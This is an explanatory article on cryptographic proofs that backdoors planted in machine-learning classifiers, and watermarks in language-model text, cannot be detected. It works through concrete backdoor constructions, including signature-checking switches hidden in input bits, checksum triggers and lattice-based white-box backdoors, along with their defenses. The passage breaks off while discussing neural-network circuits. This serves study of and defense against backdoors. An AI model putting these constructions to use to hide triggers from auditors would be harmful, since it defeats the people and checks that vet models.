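# Cryptographic undetectability guarantees for backdoors and watermarks in machine-learning models

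## What backdoors, watermarks and undetectability are

A backdoor in a machine-learning model is a hidden mechanism that lets whoever holds a secret key change the model's output. A watermark is a hidden signal in text, images or other content that lets a key holder recognise what a model produced. For years researchers hid and found both by trial and error. Cryptographers can instead define what "hidden" means and prove that finding the backdoor or watermark would be as hard as solving a mathematical problem that nobody knows how to solve in reasonable time. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gave such proofs for backdoors, and *Undetectable Watermarks for Language Models* (Christ, Gunn and Zamir, 2023) gave them for watermarks in the text that language models write.

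### A bank buys a loan classifier

Goldwasser and colleagues begin with a bank that pays an outside company to train software to decide on loan applications. The software is a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories. It takes a customer's name, age, income, address and requested amount, and returns "approve" or "deny". Before relying on the classifier, the bank tests it on applications that the trainer never saw and counts the mistakes.

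The count is a fair estimate of the error rate on the applications the bank usually receives, but it carries almost no information about very rare inputs. Suppose the classifier misbehaves on one application in a million. A test on 10,000 held-out records has about a 1% chance of including such an application, and a single wrong answer would not stand out from the ordinary errors. A malicious trainer can make the bad inputs far rarer than that. If the mechanism is triggered only when the low-order digits of a record match a secret-dependent pattern of 128 bits, a random record triggers it with probability 2⁻¹²⁸, and the chance that any of a billion random test records does so is about 3 in 10³⁰.

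Anyone who holds the secret backdoor key can alter any loan application so that it triggers the backdoor. In Goldwasser and colleagues' example, the trainer sells a "profile-cleaning" service that tells customers which few bits to change, perhaps the least significant bits of the requested amount, so that the bank approves the loan.

The bank could change records slightly and check whether the decision flips, but random changes miss the pattern for the same reason that random records do. It could also examine the model's weights, the numbers that training sets, though whether this helps depends on how the trainer built the backdoor. A backdoor is black-box undetectable if a tester who can only query the model cannot notice it, and white-box undetectable if even a tester who sees every weight cannot notice it. Quanta Magazine's *In Neural Networks, Unbreakable Locks Can Hide Invisible Doors*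 matches the first notion to a firm with no machine-learning staff, which will just try out the finished model. It matches the second to a firm that knows exactly which network it wants and lacks only the computers to train it, because that firm will examine the weights.

### Marks on content and marks on models

A language model generates text by repeatedly computing a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word) and drawing one at random. An output watermark works by influencing these draws. In the scheme that Christ and colleagues define, a setup algorithm generates a secret detection key. The embedder answers prompts in the model's place, using the key to steer the draws. The detector takes a piece of text and the key and returns true or false, without needing the prompt. If the model has only one possible answer to a question, the embedder can't mark that answer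 without visibly changing it, so detection is guaranteed only for text whose generation involved enough random choice. For ordinary prose, that roughly means text that is long enough.

Christ and colleagues also require soundness, which means the detector almost never flags text written without the key. Tools such as GPTZero, which look for statistical traces of machine authorship in unmarked text, have no such guarantee, and teachers relying on them have falsely accused students.

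In this literature, "watermark" can also mean a mark that a company puts in a trained network so that it can later prove that a copy on someone else's server is its own. Adi, Baum and colleagues (2018), in *Turning Your Weakness Into a Strength*, trained image classifiers to give chosen wrong answers on a secret set of inputs. The owner proves the claim by showing that the suspect network gives the same wrong answers. Such an ownership mark is itself a backdoor, and checking it requires querying the model. An output watermark is in the generated content instead, so its detector can work on a text even after the model that generated it is no longer available.

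The terminology is inconsistent. *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found the same trigger technique called "instructional fingerprinting" in one paper and "backdoor watermarking" in another. *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (2025) describes schemes that write a signal into a model's weights during training but are used to trace the text it generates. It is safer to classify schemes by whether the verifier learns where a text came from or whose network a server is running. Christ and colleagues' theorems are about where a text came from.

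### Distinguishers and their advantage

Cryptographers make "looks the same" precise with a game. A distinguisher is an algorithm that receives an object from one of two sources, P or Q, and outputs a guess, 1 or 0. P might produce honestly trained models and Q backdoored ones, or P plain text and Q watermarked text. The distinguisher's advantage is the gap between its behaviour on the two:

advantage = | Pr[output is 1 when the object comes from P] − Pr[output is 1 when the object comes from Q] |

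An algorithm that ignores the object and tosses a coin has advantage 0. One that is never wrong has advantage 1.

A distinguisher that outputs 1 on 50.1% of the objects from P and on 49.9% of those from Q is right 50.1% of the time and has an advantage of 0.002. This is useless on a single object. But if its user can obtain many independent objects from the same unknown source, they can take a majority vote over the guesses. The vote is right about 58% of the time with 10,000 objects, about 84% with 250,000, and nearly 98% with a million. As a rule of thumb, an advantage of ε becomes useful after about 1/ε² samples.

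Anyone with access to a chatbot can send it a million prompts, so Christ and colleagues let the distinguisher ask as many questions as it has time for, choosing each based on earlier answers. The 2024 version of their paper discusses a rival watermark, by Kuditipudi and others, for which repeated questions matter. Any single response is indistinguishable from ordinary output, but the responses are correlated with one another, and a user who collects several can notice.

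A useful definition must therefore require an advantage so small that no feasible number of samples can amplify it. Cryptographers express this with a security parameter, usually n or λ, which you can think of as the key length in bits. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps stays below some fixed power of n, such as n³. A quantity is negligible if, for every polynomial p, it is below 1/p(n) once n is large enough. So 2⁻ⁿ is negligible, but 1/n¹⁰ and the constant 0.002 are not. Two sources are computationally indistinguishable if every polynomial-time distinguisher has only negligible advantage. At an advantage of 2⁻¹²⁸, the majority vote would need around 2²⁵⁶ samples.

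The limit on running time is needed because secret keys have finite length. Someone with unlimited time could try every possible detection key on a large amount of text until one detected a watermark. With 128-bit keys and a trillion attempts per second, this would take about ten billion billion years. Some newer constructions don't need the limit. For example, the backdoors in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) are statistically undetectable, meaning that no distinguisher succeeds however much computing power it has.

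"Polynomial" and "negligible" describe how a quantity changes as n increases, so an engineer cannot tell from these terms alone whether 128 bits is enough or 1,000 are needed.

### Hardness assumptions and proofs by reduction

To prove that a backdoor or watermark is computationally hidden from every polynomial-time distinguisher, cryptographers start from a hardness assumption, the statement that no efficient algorithm solves some particular problem. They believe the assumption because capable people have tried for a long time to find such an algorithm and failed. They then give a reduction, a method for turning any successful distinguisher into a solver for that problem. Nobody can prove undetectability of this kind without an assumption, because such a proof would settle the P versus NP question, the open problem of whether every puzzle whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to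 solve.

*Can we Watermark Low-Entropy LLM Outputs?* (2026) describes a watermark that is embedded as the model generates text. At each step, the embedder draws two candidate tokens from the model's own distribution. A random function labels every token in the vocabulary 0 or 1. The embedder also has a secret stream of bits from a pseudorandom code, which is an error-correcting code whose output looks random to anyone without the key. If the two candidates have different labels, the embedder keeps the one whose label equals the current secret bit. If the labels are the same, it picks one with equal probability. The labels of the finished text then match the secret bits more often than they would by chance, and the detector can check for this.

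If the secret bits were true coin flips, each candidate would survive with probability exactly 1/2, whatever the labels are. The chosen token would then follow exactly the distribution of the unmarked model, so there would be nothing to detect.

Suppose someone has an efficient test that separates watermarked text from plain text with advantage 0.002. That person can also use it to guess whether a stream of bits is random or came from the code, by running the embedder with those bits and applying the test to the resulting text. Random bits produce plain text and the code's bits produce watermarked text, so the test separates the two kinds of bits with the same advantage of 0.002. If no efficient algorithm can separate the code's bits from random ones by more than a negligible margin, then no such test exists. According to *Attribute-based Undetectable Watermarking for Generative AI Models*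 (2026), researchers have built codes that meet this condition, assuming that learning parity with noise is hard. This is the problem of recovering a secret string of bits from many sums of its bits (each recorded only as odd or even) when some of the sums are wrong.

One-way functions, which are easy to compute and hard to invert, are among the other tools that much of the theory relies on. For example, a computer can quickly multiply two large primes, but no known method lets an ordinary computer recover them from the product in a practical amount of time. The existence of one-way functions is one of the weakest assumptions in cryptography, and it is enough for both Goldwasser and colleagues' black-box backdoor and Christ and colleagues' watermark.

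A digital signature scheme has a private signing key, which produces a signature on a message, and a public verification key, which anyone can use to check that signature. An adversary who has seen valid signatures on many messages of their own choosing still cannot make one for a new message. Signatures are useful for planting a backdoor because valid ones are easy to recognise and practically impossible to produce by accident.

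A lattice is an infinite, regular grid of points. Quanta Magazine's *Celebrated Cryptography Algorithm Gets an Upgrade* (2023) gives the example of all the points reachable by adding and subtracting copies of [3, 2] and [1, 4]. Subtracting the second vector from the first gives [2, −2], the shortest vector in that lattice. Finding the shortest vector is easy in two dimensions, but in hundreds of dimensions, when the starting vectors are long and far from perpendicular, nobody knows an efficient way to find even an approximately shortest one. The white-box backdoor that Goldwasser and colleagues hide in the randomness of training depends on this difficulty.

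Hardness assumptions sometimes fail. In July 2022, two researchers used a laptop to break, in an hour, an encryption scheme that dated from 2011 and was still a candidate for a US standard (Quanta Magazine, *‘Post-Quantum’ Cryptography Scheme Is Cracked on a Laptop*, 2022). In October 2026, an OpenAI model refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that 3-SAT, a basic problem of logic, takes exponential time. Hundreds of papers had relied on the hypothesis. The new algorithm runs in subexponential but not polynomial time, so P versus NP remains open (Enter.co, *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial*).

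On November 30, 2026, Anthropic published a quantum algorithm, found with unreleased Claude models, for certain problems on structured lattices, whose extra algebraic regularity makes encryption schemes more efficient. IT-Administrator's *Anthropic rüttelt an Post-Quanten-Kryptografie* reports the reviewing cryptographers' estimate that even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would be far too few for the attack at the sizes in use. Anthropic's statement, reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Says It Found A Theoretical Way To Crack Encryption* (2026), expresses less long-term confidence in structured lattices and more in unstructured ones. Goldwasser and colleagues' white-box proof relies on arbitrary lattices, without the extra structure, so this episode if anything strengthens it. Knodel's *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test* (2026) explains that, in general,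 weakening a hardness assumption does not necessarily break a scheme that uses it.

### One definition, opposite interests

In the bank's case the distinguisher is the auditor, so a proof of undetectability is a proof that the audit will fail. Goldwasser and colleagues accept that anyone who uses a classifier from an untrusted trainer must assume the risk that it contains a backdoor. Undetectability also means that the backdoored model is about as accurate as an honest one, since an accuracy test would reveal any noticeable drop in performance.

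The same reasoning helps the provider of a chatbot. If watermarking made a model worse at arithmetic, or duller, in a way that an efficient test could measure, that test would distinguish the watermarked model from the original, which the proof rules out. Christ and colleagues can therefore promise identical quality without defining quality, which would be hard to do.

Undetectability also hides the watermark from people who want to remove it. They cannot tell whether a text carries a watermark or whether their edits have removed it, though they can still edit blindly. Christ and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, no undetectable watermark can be completely unremovable, so undetectability and resistance to removal are separate properties.

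Undetectability serves opposed interests in backdoors and watermarks, so a mathematical breakthrough would have opposed consequences. A fast algorithm for finding short lattice vectors would give the bank a way to find the white-box backdoor, while a fast algorithm for learning parity with noise would let users detect watermarks whose pseudorandomness depends on that problem.

### What counts as evidence

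Unlike testing, a proof covers every efficient distinguisher, including those nobody has invented yet. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) describes the alternative to proof, in which one group proposes an attack, another proposes a defence, and the cycle repeats with no formal guarantee on either side. But a proof applies only to the object in the theorem, under the stated assumption and for large enough n. It may not cover a product that departs from the theorem's specification, for instance by rounding its numbers differently.

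Implementations show whether a construction runs, how large and slow it is, and what skills it takes to build. The threat from an outside trainer depends a good deal on whether planting a backdoor requires specialised cryptographic software or only ordinary numerical libraries. But if an implemented backdoor evades ten known detectors, the result applies only to those ten.

Cryptanalysis, the attempt to break schemes, supplies the concrete numbers that asymptotic definitions leave out. In July 2026 Anthropic published an attack on HAWK, a lattice-based signature scheme, that it had found with its Mythos Preview model. CyberScoop reported that the attack halves the effective key strength, so keys would have to be twice as long to stay as safe. Failed attacks are also evidence, though weaker, and they are the main reason to believe any hardness assumption. Vinod Vaikuntanathan, a co-author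 of the backdoor paper, told NPR (*Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption*, 2026) that only attempts to break cryptography with the best available tools would make people trust it more.

Tests of a whole detection pipeline cover every step between a piece of content and the verdict "watermarked" or "not watermarked". For images, these steps can include a neural network that recovers the hidden signal from the pixels, and a theorem about the underlying code does not extend to that network. Such tests can expose faults that no proof would have revealed, but they measure rare events poorly. If a detector raises no false alarm on 10,000 human-made items, the tester can conclude with 95% confidence that the false-alarm rate on items of that sort is below about 3 in 10,000. Cryptographic soundness concerns probabilities more like 2⁻¹²⁸, and it holds for any fixed item,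 including one that would never have turned up in the sample.

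## Formal definitions of an undetectable backdoor

Goldwasser and colleagues define a backdoor by comparing dishonest training with the training the bank ordered. Suppose the bank and the outside company agree on a training algorithm, Train, which draws labelled loan records from a data distribution D and returns a classifier h. A dishonest company secretly runs a different algorithm, Backdoor, on records from the same distribution, and gets a classifier h̃ and a backdoor key, bk. The key holder can run a third algorithm, Activate, which takes a record x and the key and returns an altered record x′.

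If −1 stands for "deny" and +1 for "approve", the altered record must satisfy two conditions:

distance(x, x′) ≤ γ  and  h̃(x′) = −h̃(x)

The bound γ limits how much Activate may change a record, as measured by a distance such as the number of entries that differ. The conditions must hold for every x in a stated set of inputs, ideally the set of all possible inputs. For models that output a number between −1 and +1, the key holder also chooses one of the two extremes as a target, and Activate must bring the output to within a stated margin of it.

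A backdoor can meet both conditions without being hidden. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) describes a crude example. The trainer adds a check for a password in the least significant bits of the record. If the password is there, the program returns whatever answer the neighbouring bits encode. Anyone who reads the program can find the password.

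### The indistinguishability condition

A backdoor is undetectable with respect to Train if, for every data distribution D and every polynomial-time distinguisher A,

| Pr[A(h) = 1] − Pr[A(h̃) = 1] | ≤ negl(n)

Here h is a fresh output of Train, h̃ is a fresh output of Backdoor, and negl(n) is a negligible function of the security parameter n. The distinguisher A never receives bk. The probabilities are taken over the training records, the random numbers used in training, the choice of key, and A's coin tosses.

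The condition compares two distributions over models, because any single backdoored model can be recognised by a fast algorithm that stores a copy of it and outputs 1 on an exact match. Storing a copy is useless only because Backdoor draws a new key on every run. Kalavasis and colleagues use the same reasoning to reject a design in which the backdoor opens for anyone who can solve a hard logic puzzle built into the model. If the puzzle is fixed, a distinguisher can contain the solution. The trainer therefore needs a way to generate puzzles that are hard on average, which cryptographic hardness assumptions supply.

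### What the auditor can see

The same inequality defines black-box and white-box undetectability, but A can only query the model in the black-box case and receives the whole model in the white-box case. In Goldwasser and colleagues' white-box proof, A also receives the training data.

In these definitions, "white-box" and "black-box" describe the auditor's access to the model. Elsewhere in computer security, they often describe how much an attacker knows about the target. Here the attacker is the trainer, who built the model and knows everything about it in both cases.

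White-box undetectability implies black-box undetectability, because an auditor who has the weights can run the model on any input. The converse fails for the password backdoor, because an auditor limited to queries will practically never guess a long random password, but an auditor with the code can read it. Goldwasser and colleagues also define a weaker notion for auditors who see only averages, such as the model's overall error rate.

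### Non-replicability and persistence

The password backdoor can also be copied. A customer who buys one "cleaned" loan application can find the password in it and start a rival service. A backdoor is non-replicable if seeing activated examples does not help anyone without the key make new ones.

To make this precise, Goldwasser and colleagues compare two situations. In the "real" one, an adversary has the backdoored model and can also ask the key holder to activate any records the adversary likes. In the "ideal" one, an adversary has only the model. Each tries to produce a pair of records that lie within γ of each other and receive different answers. The backdoor is non-replicable if, for every efficient real-world adversary, there is an efficient ideal-world adversary such that

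Pr[real adversary succeeds] − Pr[ideal adversary succeeds] ≤ negl(n)

The definition has to be comparative because many classifiers have such pairs anyway, and a clever adversary may find some without help. The altered record in the pair must also differ from every record that the key holder supplied. Otherwise, the adversary could take one activated record, pair it with another ordinary record nearby, and present this as a new success.

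Non-replicability and undetectability are independent properties. In the white-box backdoor that Goldwasser and colleagues hide in random features, Activate adds the key to the record. Someone who buys a single altered record can therefore subtract the original to recover the key and use the backdoor themselves, even though no efficient auditor can detect the backdoor in the weights.

A customer might also train the delivered network a little further, hoping to disrupt whatever is hidden in it. The usual method is gradient descent, which repeatedly replaces the weights w by w − η∇ℓ(w). The loss ℓ measures the network's errors on some data, ∇ℓ(w) is the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and η is a small step size. Goldwasser and colleagues call a network persistent with respect to ℓ if

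∇ℓ(w) = 0

Each gradient descent step then leaves every weight unchanged, so the backdoor survives. This condition is stricter than survival alone, since a backdoor could keep working even as the weights change. It covers only gradient descent, not a customer who deletes neurons or adds noise to the weights. It is also hard to reconcile with white-box undetectability, because an auditor who has the weights can compute the gradient, and a gradient of exactly zero on every loss would be suspicious in a network that Train had supposedly produced by gradient descent. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether a white-box undetectable backdoor can survive further training.

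### Equal accuracy and rare triggers

The inequality implies that the backdoored classifier must be as accurate as the honest one. A distinguisher can draw one labelled record from D, run the model on it and output 1 if the answer is wrong. Its advantage is the difference between the average error rates of the two kinds of model. If Train's models averaged 5% errors and Backdoor's 6%, this simple test would have an advantage of 0.01, which is not negligible.

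Activated inputs must be vanishingly rare in ordinary data for the same reason. If one in a thousand ordinary records activated the backdoor and turned a right answer into a wrong one, the error rate would rise by 0.1 percentage points, and the one-record test would have an advantage of 0.001.

But every input can still be close to a rare one. Only a 2⁻¹²⁸ fraction of long bit strings end in a given 128-bit password, yet any long string can be made to end in it by flipping at most 128 bits.

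### Backdoored inputs and adversarial examples

Even honestly trained classifiers usually have adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly so that the classifier gets them wrong. Backdoored inputs fit this description, but Goldwasser and colleagues give four reasons for treating them separately. First, a trainer can plant a backdoor even when Train guarantees that its classifiers have no adversarial examples. Second, anyone may find a natural adversarial example, but producing a backdoored input requires a key. Third, a trainer who can prove that they ran the prescribed algorithm on the prescribed data can still plant a backdoor by tampering with the random numbers. Fourth, a backdoor can work with a much smaller change to the input. For geometric reasons, a typical random input with d coordinates is within a distance of about √d of a point that the classifier labels differently,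 while their backdoor needs a change of only about d^ε, where ε can be any small positive number. With a million coordinates and ε = 0.1, these distances are 1,000 and about 4, ignoring constant factors.

Good constructions require a key to exploit the backdoor, but the definition does not guarantee this. Suppose Train always produces classifiers with adversarial examples that a standard search finds easily. A trainer could run Train honestly, call a copy of the model the "backdoor key", and let Activate perform the search. This would satisfy every condition above and be perfectly undetectable, because the trainer did not tamper with the model. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* points out this gap in the 2022 paper, which did not analyse what people without the key could achieve. For the backdoor in random features, people without the key can do better than the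 key holder. The 2026 paper therefore adds a requirement on "backdoor strength", the ratio between what the key makes possible and what is feasible without it.

Experiments also show how much the two phenomena can overlap. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (Eggen, Reiestad et al., 2026) applied the same triggers to clean and backdoored image classifiers. In one network, the trigger made the backdoored version mistake cars for trucks 95% of the time and the clean version 91% of the time, so the backdoor contributed almost nothing. Another trigger, meant to make the classifier mistake one type of blood cell for another, succeeded 89% of the time on the backdoored version and never on the clean one. A trigger's success rate therefore means little without a test of the same trigger on a clean model.

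### Why outsiders cannot certify robustness

A classifier is robust if no small change to an input flips its answer. The bank wants a certifier, an efficient program that examines a finished classifier and approves it only if it is robust. Suppose Train always produces robust classifiers and has an undetectable backdoor. A certifier is a distinguisher that outputs 1 when it approves, so it must approve backdoored classifiers as often as honest ones, up to a negligible difference. If it approves 99% of the robust classifiers that Train produces, it also approves about 99% of the backdoored ones, in which every input has an adversarial example. A certifier that rejects nearly all the backdoored classifiers must also reject nearly all of Train's robust ones.

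Goldwasser and colleagues point out that this argument applies to any robust training algorithm that anyone may invent in future. If one-way functions exist, every training algorithm has a black-box undetectable backdoor, so certification by queries alone is impossible. If the certifier can read the weights, the argument holds only for training algorithms for which someone has constructed a white-box undetectable backdoor. It also applies only to certifiers who examine the model only after training. A bank that supplies the random numbers and demands proof that the company used them is in a stronger position.

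### Undetectable among which honest models?

The inequality has Train on one side, so a backdoor is undetectable only relative to a specified honest training algorithm. In the construction by Kalavasis and colleagues, the honest algorithm trains a network and then obfuscates it to protect trade secrets. It uses indistinguishability obfuscation, which rewrites programs so that no efficient algorithm can distinguish the rewritten versions of two equally large programs with the same behaviour. The backdoored networks are white-box undetectable among other networks obfuscated this way. A network straight out of training would look very different from an obfuscated one, backdoored or not, so a customer who had ordered an ordinary network could tell that they had received something else, even without detecting a backdoor.

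Kalavasis and colleagues think it unlikely that every training procedure has a white-box undetectable backdoor. For example, if Train used no randomness, an auditor with the same data could rerun it and compare the two networks weight by weight. A white-box backdoor can therefore be undetectable only if honest runs produce varying weights and the backdoored weights are hard to distinguish from them.

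In Goldwasser and colleagues' white-box proofs, the variation among honestly trained networks is known because the honest algorithm draws the hidden weights from a standard normal distribution. But a network downloaded from a public repository is a single set of numbers produced by a long optimisation, and nobody can write down the distribution it came from. Without that distribution, one of the two probabilities in the inequality has no definite value.

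Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, get round this by constructing an honest distribution. They add random noise to some of the weights of one clean pre-trained classifier. They show that if the classifier's decision margin is wide enough, the noisy copies give the same label as the original on every input. The copies are therefore clean, and any sound detector must classify them as clean. The backdoored network has the same kind of noise plus a faint hidden pattern, and telling the two apart is as hard as a well-studied statistical problem. Their standard is looser than the one above, since the distinguisher's advantage must shrink towards zero as the network grows but need not become negligible.

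Eggen and colleagues object that the noisy copies do not form a naturally occurring distribution. Choudhary and colleagues answer that they need not, because a detector claimed to work on all models must work on these too. Their argument does rule out a detector that is right about every network, but a repository could still refuse networks with this sort of noise, which would exclude only a few harmless ones that hardly anyone would upload. An auditor who has the original classifier can also see that someone has altered it, though not whether the alteration is malicious.

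In Choudhary and colleagues' experiments, the backdoored networks also lost accuracy, scoring between 1.5 and 8.5 percentage points below the clean originals. If the noisy copies match the original on every input, an auditor who knows the original's score could detect an 8-point gap with a few hundred test images. If the noise caused the loss, the copies do not match the original. The theorem still holds, because it describes what happens as networks grow without limit, but networks of the sizes tested do not meet the guarantee.

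Eggen and colleagues keep the natural distribution but conjecture undetectability rather than proving it. The auditor has one set of weights and must decide which of two unknown distributions it came from, and they conjecture that no practical test can do this. One reason is that training itself leaves strong patterns in the weights, so an unusual direction could be a planted backdoor or a feature learned in ordinary training. Unlike the hardness of a lattice problem, this obstacle comes partly from the auditor's ignorance, which an auditor with enough data and computing power could reduce by training a set of clean networks for comparison. Eggen and colleagues assume that the auditor cannot do so, which is reasonable for a customer who outsourced training because of its cost, but less so for a government laboratory. They describe the mathematical characterisation of trained weights as an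 open problem.

### Detecting, triggering, reconstructing and removing

Undetectability concerns only whether a defender can tell that a backdoor exists. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, distinguishes detecting a backdoor from finding an input that triggers it, reconstructing the rule that determines which inputs are triggers, and removing the backdoor behaviour without identifying the rule.

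An auditor can succeed at one of these tasks and still fail at another. Goldwasser and colleagues' black-box backdoor contains a routine that checks for a valid digital signature in the input. An auditor who reads the weights may well find this routine and learn that the backdoor exists and exactly what its trigger rule is, but still cannot produce a triggering input, because that would mean forging a signature. In contrast, nobody can efficiently detect the backdoor in random features, yet people without the key can find small input changes that flip the classifier's answer. They can't tell whether the weakness they have found was planted or natural.

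Reconstruction matters when the attacker can make endless new triggers, because blocking known ones then achieves little. Kaneko counts it as a success if the defender produces a rule that disagrees with the true one on at most a small fraction of inputs. On ordinary data, the rule "nothing is a trigger" would be useless despite being right almost always, so Kaneko gives the defender labelled examples from the distribution on which the attacker trained and tested the backdoor, which can be rich in triggers. Obtaining such examples is a separate difficulty, and in practice they come from deliberate attempts to provoke the model or from investigating an attack.

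*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies a defender who has the model and must decide, when a suspicious input arrives, whether it is a trigger. Having the input makes this easier than searching for a trigger. Christiano and colleagues chose this task because Goldwasser and colleagues had already shown that detecting a backdoored model without a suspicious input can be impossible.

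A backdoor can be removed without being detected, so an undetectability proof does not rule out removal. *Backdoors in ML* (Alam and Saalmann, 2026) compares this to washing one's hands without knowing whether there are germs on them. A bank could add random noise to several copies of each application and take the classifier's majority decision, whether or not the classifier is backdoored. However, noise strong enough to drown out the key holder's changes may also make decisions on ordinary applications less accurate.

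## Proofs that any classifier can be backdoored, using signatures and obfuscation

The black-box backdoor of Goldwasser and colleagues works on any classifier because it doesn't change the classifier itself. The attacker adds a second program that checks each input for a secret mark and replaces the classifier's output when the mark is there. This doesn't require the training data, so the attacker could be anyone who handles the finished model before the bank receives it, not just the company that trained it.

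### A checksum that overrules the classifier

A simple version of the backdoor needs no cryptography. It represents the input as a list of d bits, for example the signs of its d numbers. The attacker divides the positions into n groups and tosses a coin for each group to decide whether its number of 1s should be odd or even. An input passes the checksum if every group meets its target. The attacker also picks one position as the output bit. If an input passes, the switch returns the answer that the output bit encodes. Otherwise it returns the classifier's own answer.

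Suppose the input is 1011 0110 0001, in three groups, and every group's target is "odd". The groups contain three, two and one 1s, so only the middle group has the wrong parity, and flipping any one of its bits makes the input pass. In general, the key holder sets the output bit and then flips at most one bit per group, for at most n + 1 changes. If each bit is the sign of a number, the key holder can flip the sign of the number closest to zero in each group, which changes the input very little.

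Because the targets are chosen by fair coin tosses, any fixed input passes with probability 2⁻ⁿ. A tester who sends q queries therefore finds a passing input with probability at most q/2ⁿ. Choosing queries based on earlier answers does not help, because until the first hit every answer comes from the original classifier and carries no information about the targets. This bound needs no hardness assumption, so it holds for a tester with only query access, regardless of their computing power.

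The checksum is weak because others can copy it. Anyone who reads the network can find the groups and their targets. A buyer who has never seen the network can work them out from slightly more than d varied activated inputs. Each group's rule is a linear equation in the input bits, modulo 2, and every activated input satisfies all n equations. Gaussian elimination, the standard method for solving linear systems, finds the equations these inputs share.

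### Replacing the checksum with a signature

To stop copying, Goldwasser and colleagues replace the checksum with a digital signature. They read the input as three parts: a message w, which is most of the input, a single output bit y, and a block σ that is as long as a signature. The attacker generates a signing key and a verification key, vk. The verification key goes into the model, and the signing key is the backdoor key. If h is the original classifier, the backdoored one computes

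h̃(w, y, σ) = (−1)^y  if Verify(vk, (w, y), σ) accepts

h̃(w, y, σ) = h(w, y, σ)  otherwise

To get a loan approved, the key holder sets y to 0, signs w and y together, and replaces σ with the signature. The verifier accepts, and the model returns +1 ("approve") regardless of what h would have returned. For an n-bit signature, these edits change at most n + 1 bits of the application.

The signature covers everything in the application except itself, so a customer cannot move it to another application or use it to turn an approval into a denial. *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks* (Ngo, Chattopadhyay and Maitra, 2025) adapts the construction to image classifiers. The attacker signs a chosen text together with the image's true label, then hides this message and its signature in the lowest bits of certain pixels. A decoder extracts them, and if the signature is valid, the model swaps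 the top class's score with that of another class. As described, the signature does not cover the picture, so someone who buys one altered image could copy the marked bits into another image, where the signature would still be valid. The paper's proof of non-replicability treats every new image that activates the backdoor as a forgery, which is correct only if the message comes from the image itself.

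### A 512-bit signature in a small image

A 28-by-28 greyscale image has 784 pixels. If each pixel's brightness is a number from 0 to 255, stored in eight bits, the image has 6,272 bits. The attacker can reserve the lowest bit of each of 512 pixels for the signature and the lowest bit of one more pixel for y. The other 5,759 bits are the message.

Flipping a pixel's lowest bit changes its brightness by one step out of 255, which is too little to see. About half of the 513 reserved bits already have the right value by chance, so the key holder typically alters around 256 pixels. Software could still detect scattered 1s in a background that was pure black. This would not contradict the theorem, because its undetectability guarantee covers only the model, not the altered inputs.

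A given ordinary image would pass a 512-bit checksum with probability 2⁻⁵¹², or about 7 in 10¹⁵⁵. For a signature, the probability depends on how many valid signatures each message has. Ed25519, a widely used scheme with 512-bit signatures, has about 2²⁵² per message, so random bits pass with probability about 2⁻²⁶⁰, or 5 in 10⁷⁹. A tester who had checked a trillion images per second since the Big Bang would almost certainly not have found one that passes.

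Real images are not random. A black background, for example, puts long runs of zeros where the signature should be. Unforgeability also makes it very unlikely that such an image passes the signature check by accident. If an image fixed before the attacker generated the keys had a noticeable chance of passing, a forger could submit that image.

Forging a signature deliberately is much easier than waiting for a valid one to occur by chance. The best known classical attack on Ed25519 computes the signing key in roughly 2¹²⁶ steps, which is still infeasible, but a large quantum computer could do it quickly. Ngo and colleagues point out that an attacker planting a backdoor could use a quantum-resistant scheme instead. Such signatures tend to be long. The shortest in the lattice-based standard ML-DSA have 19,360 bits, three times as many as this image contains, though they would fit easily into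 the lowest bits of an ordinary colour photograph.

### Why queries and bought examples do not help

The proof of black-box undetectability turns a successful tester into a signature forger. The forger receives a verification key but no signing key. It trains an honest classifier h, builds the backdoored version around the verification key, and lets the tester query it. The backdoored model and h give the same answer to every query that lacks a valid signature, so the tester can distinguish them only by submitting an input with a valid signature. The forger checks each query for a valid signature and keeps any input that has one as its forgery. A tester with an advantage of 0.01 would therefore yield a forgery at least 1% of the time, which a secure signature scheme rules out.

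The forger knows the entire backdoored model, including the verification key, so the argument proves more than black-box undetectability. Even someone who reads every weight cannot efficiently find any input on which h̃ and h disagree.

To prove non-replicability, suppose an adversary buys many activated applications and then makes a new one. Any valid signature in the new application would be a forgery. Goldwasser and colleagues require strong unforgeability, which means that nobody without the signing key can make even a second signature on a message that the key holder has already signed. Any success must therefore come from a weakness that h had before the attack.

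The purchases gave the buyer at most a negligible advantage, because someone who had bought nothing could have found the same weakness. They would generate a fresh pair of keys, put the new verification key into a copy of the model, and run the buyer's algorithm on the copy, using the new signing key to supply the activated applications it needs. The two models can disagree only on inputs with a valid signature under one of the keys, so a weakness that the algorithm finds in the copy is also in the original.

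Both proofs need only a secure signature scheme, which can be built from one-way functions. In an early design by Leslie Lamport, the signer picks two random secret strings for each bit of a future message, one for 0 and one for 1, and publishes the value of a one-way function f on each string. To sign, the signer reveals the string that matches each bit of the message, and anyone can check the signature by applying f and comparing the results with the published values. Forging a signature on a different message requires at least one string that the signer has not revealed, and finding it would mean inverting f. Each key is safe for only one message, but later constructions allow any number of messages and can use any one-way function.

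The definition covers only the model's answers. Users can also observe how long a real server takes to answer, and a poorly implemented verifier might be noticeably slow.

### What a reader of the weights would see

Everything so far could be ordinary software wrapped around a model, but if the bank ordered a neural network, the verifier and the switch must be neural networks too. A perceptron, the simplest artificial neuron, outputs 1 if a weighted sum of its inputs reaches a threshold. With two inputs, each with a weight of 1, and a threshold of 2, it computes AND. Other small integer weights and thresholds give OR and NOT. Replacing each gate with a perceptron therefore turns any digital circuit into a neural network of the same depth.

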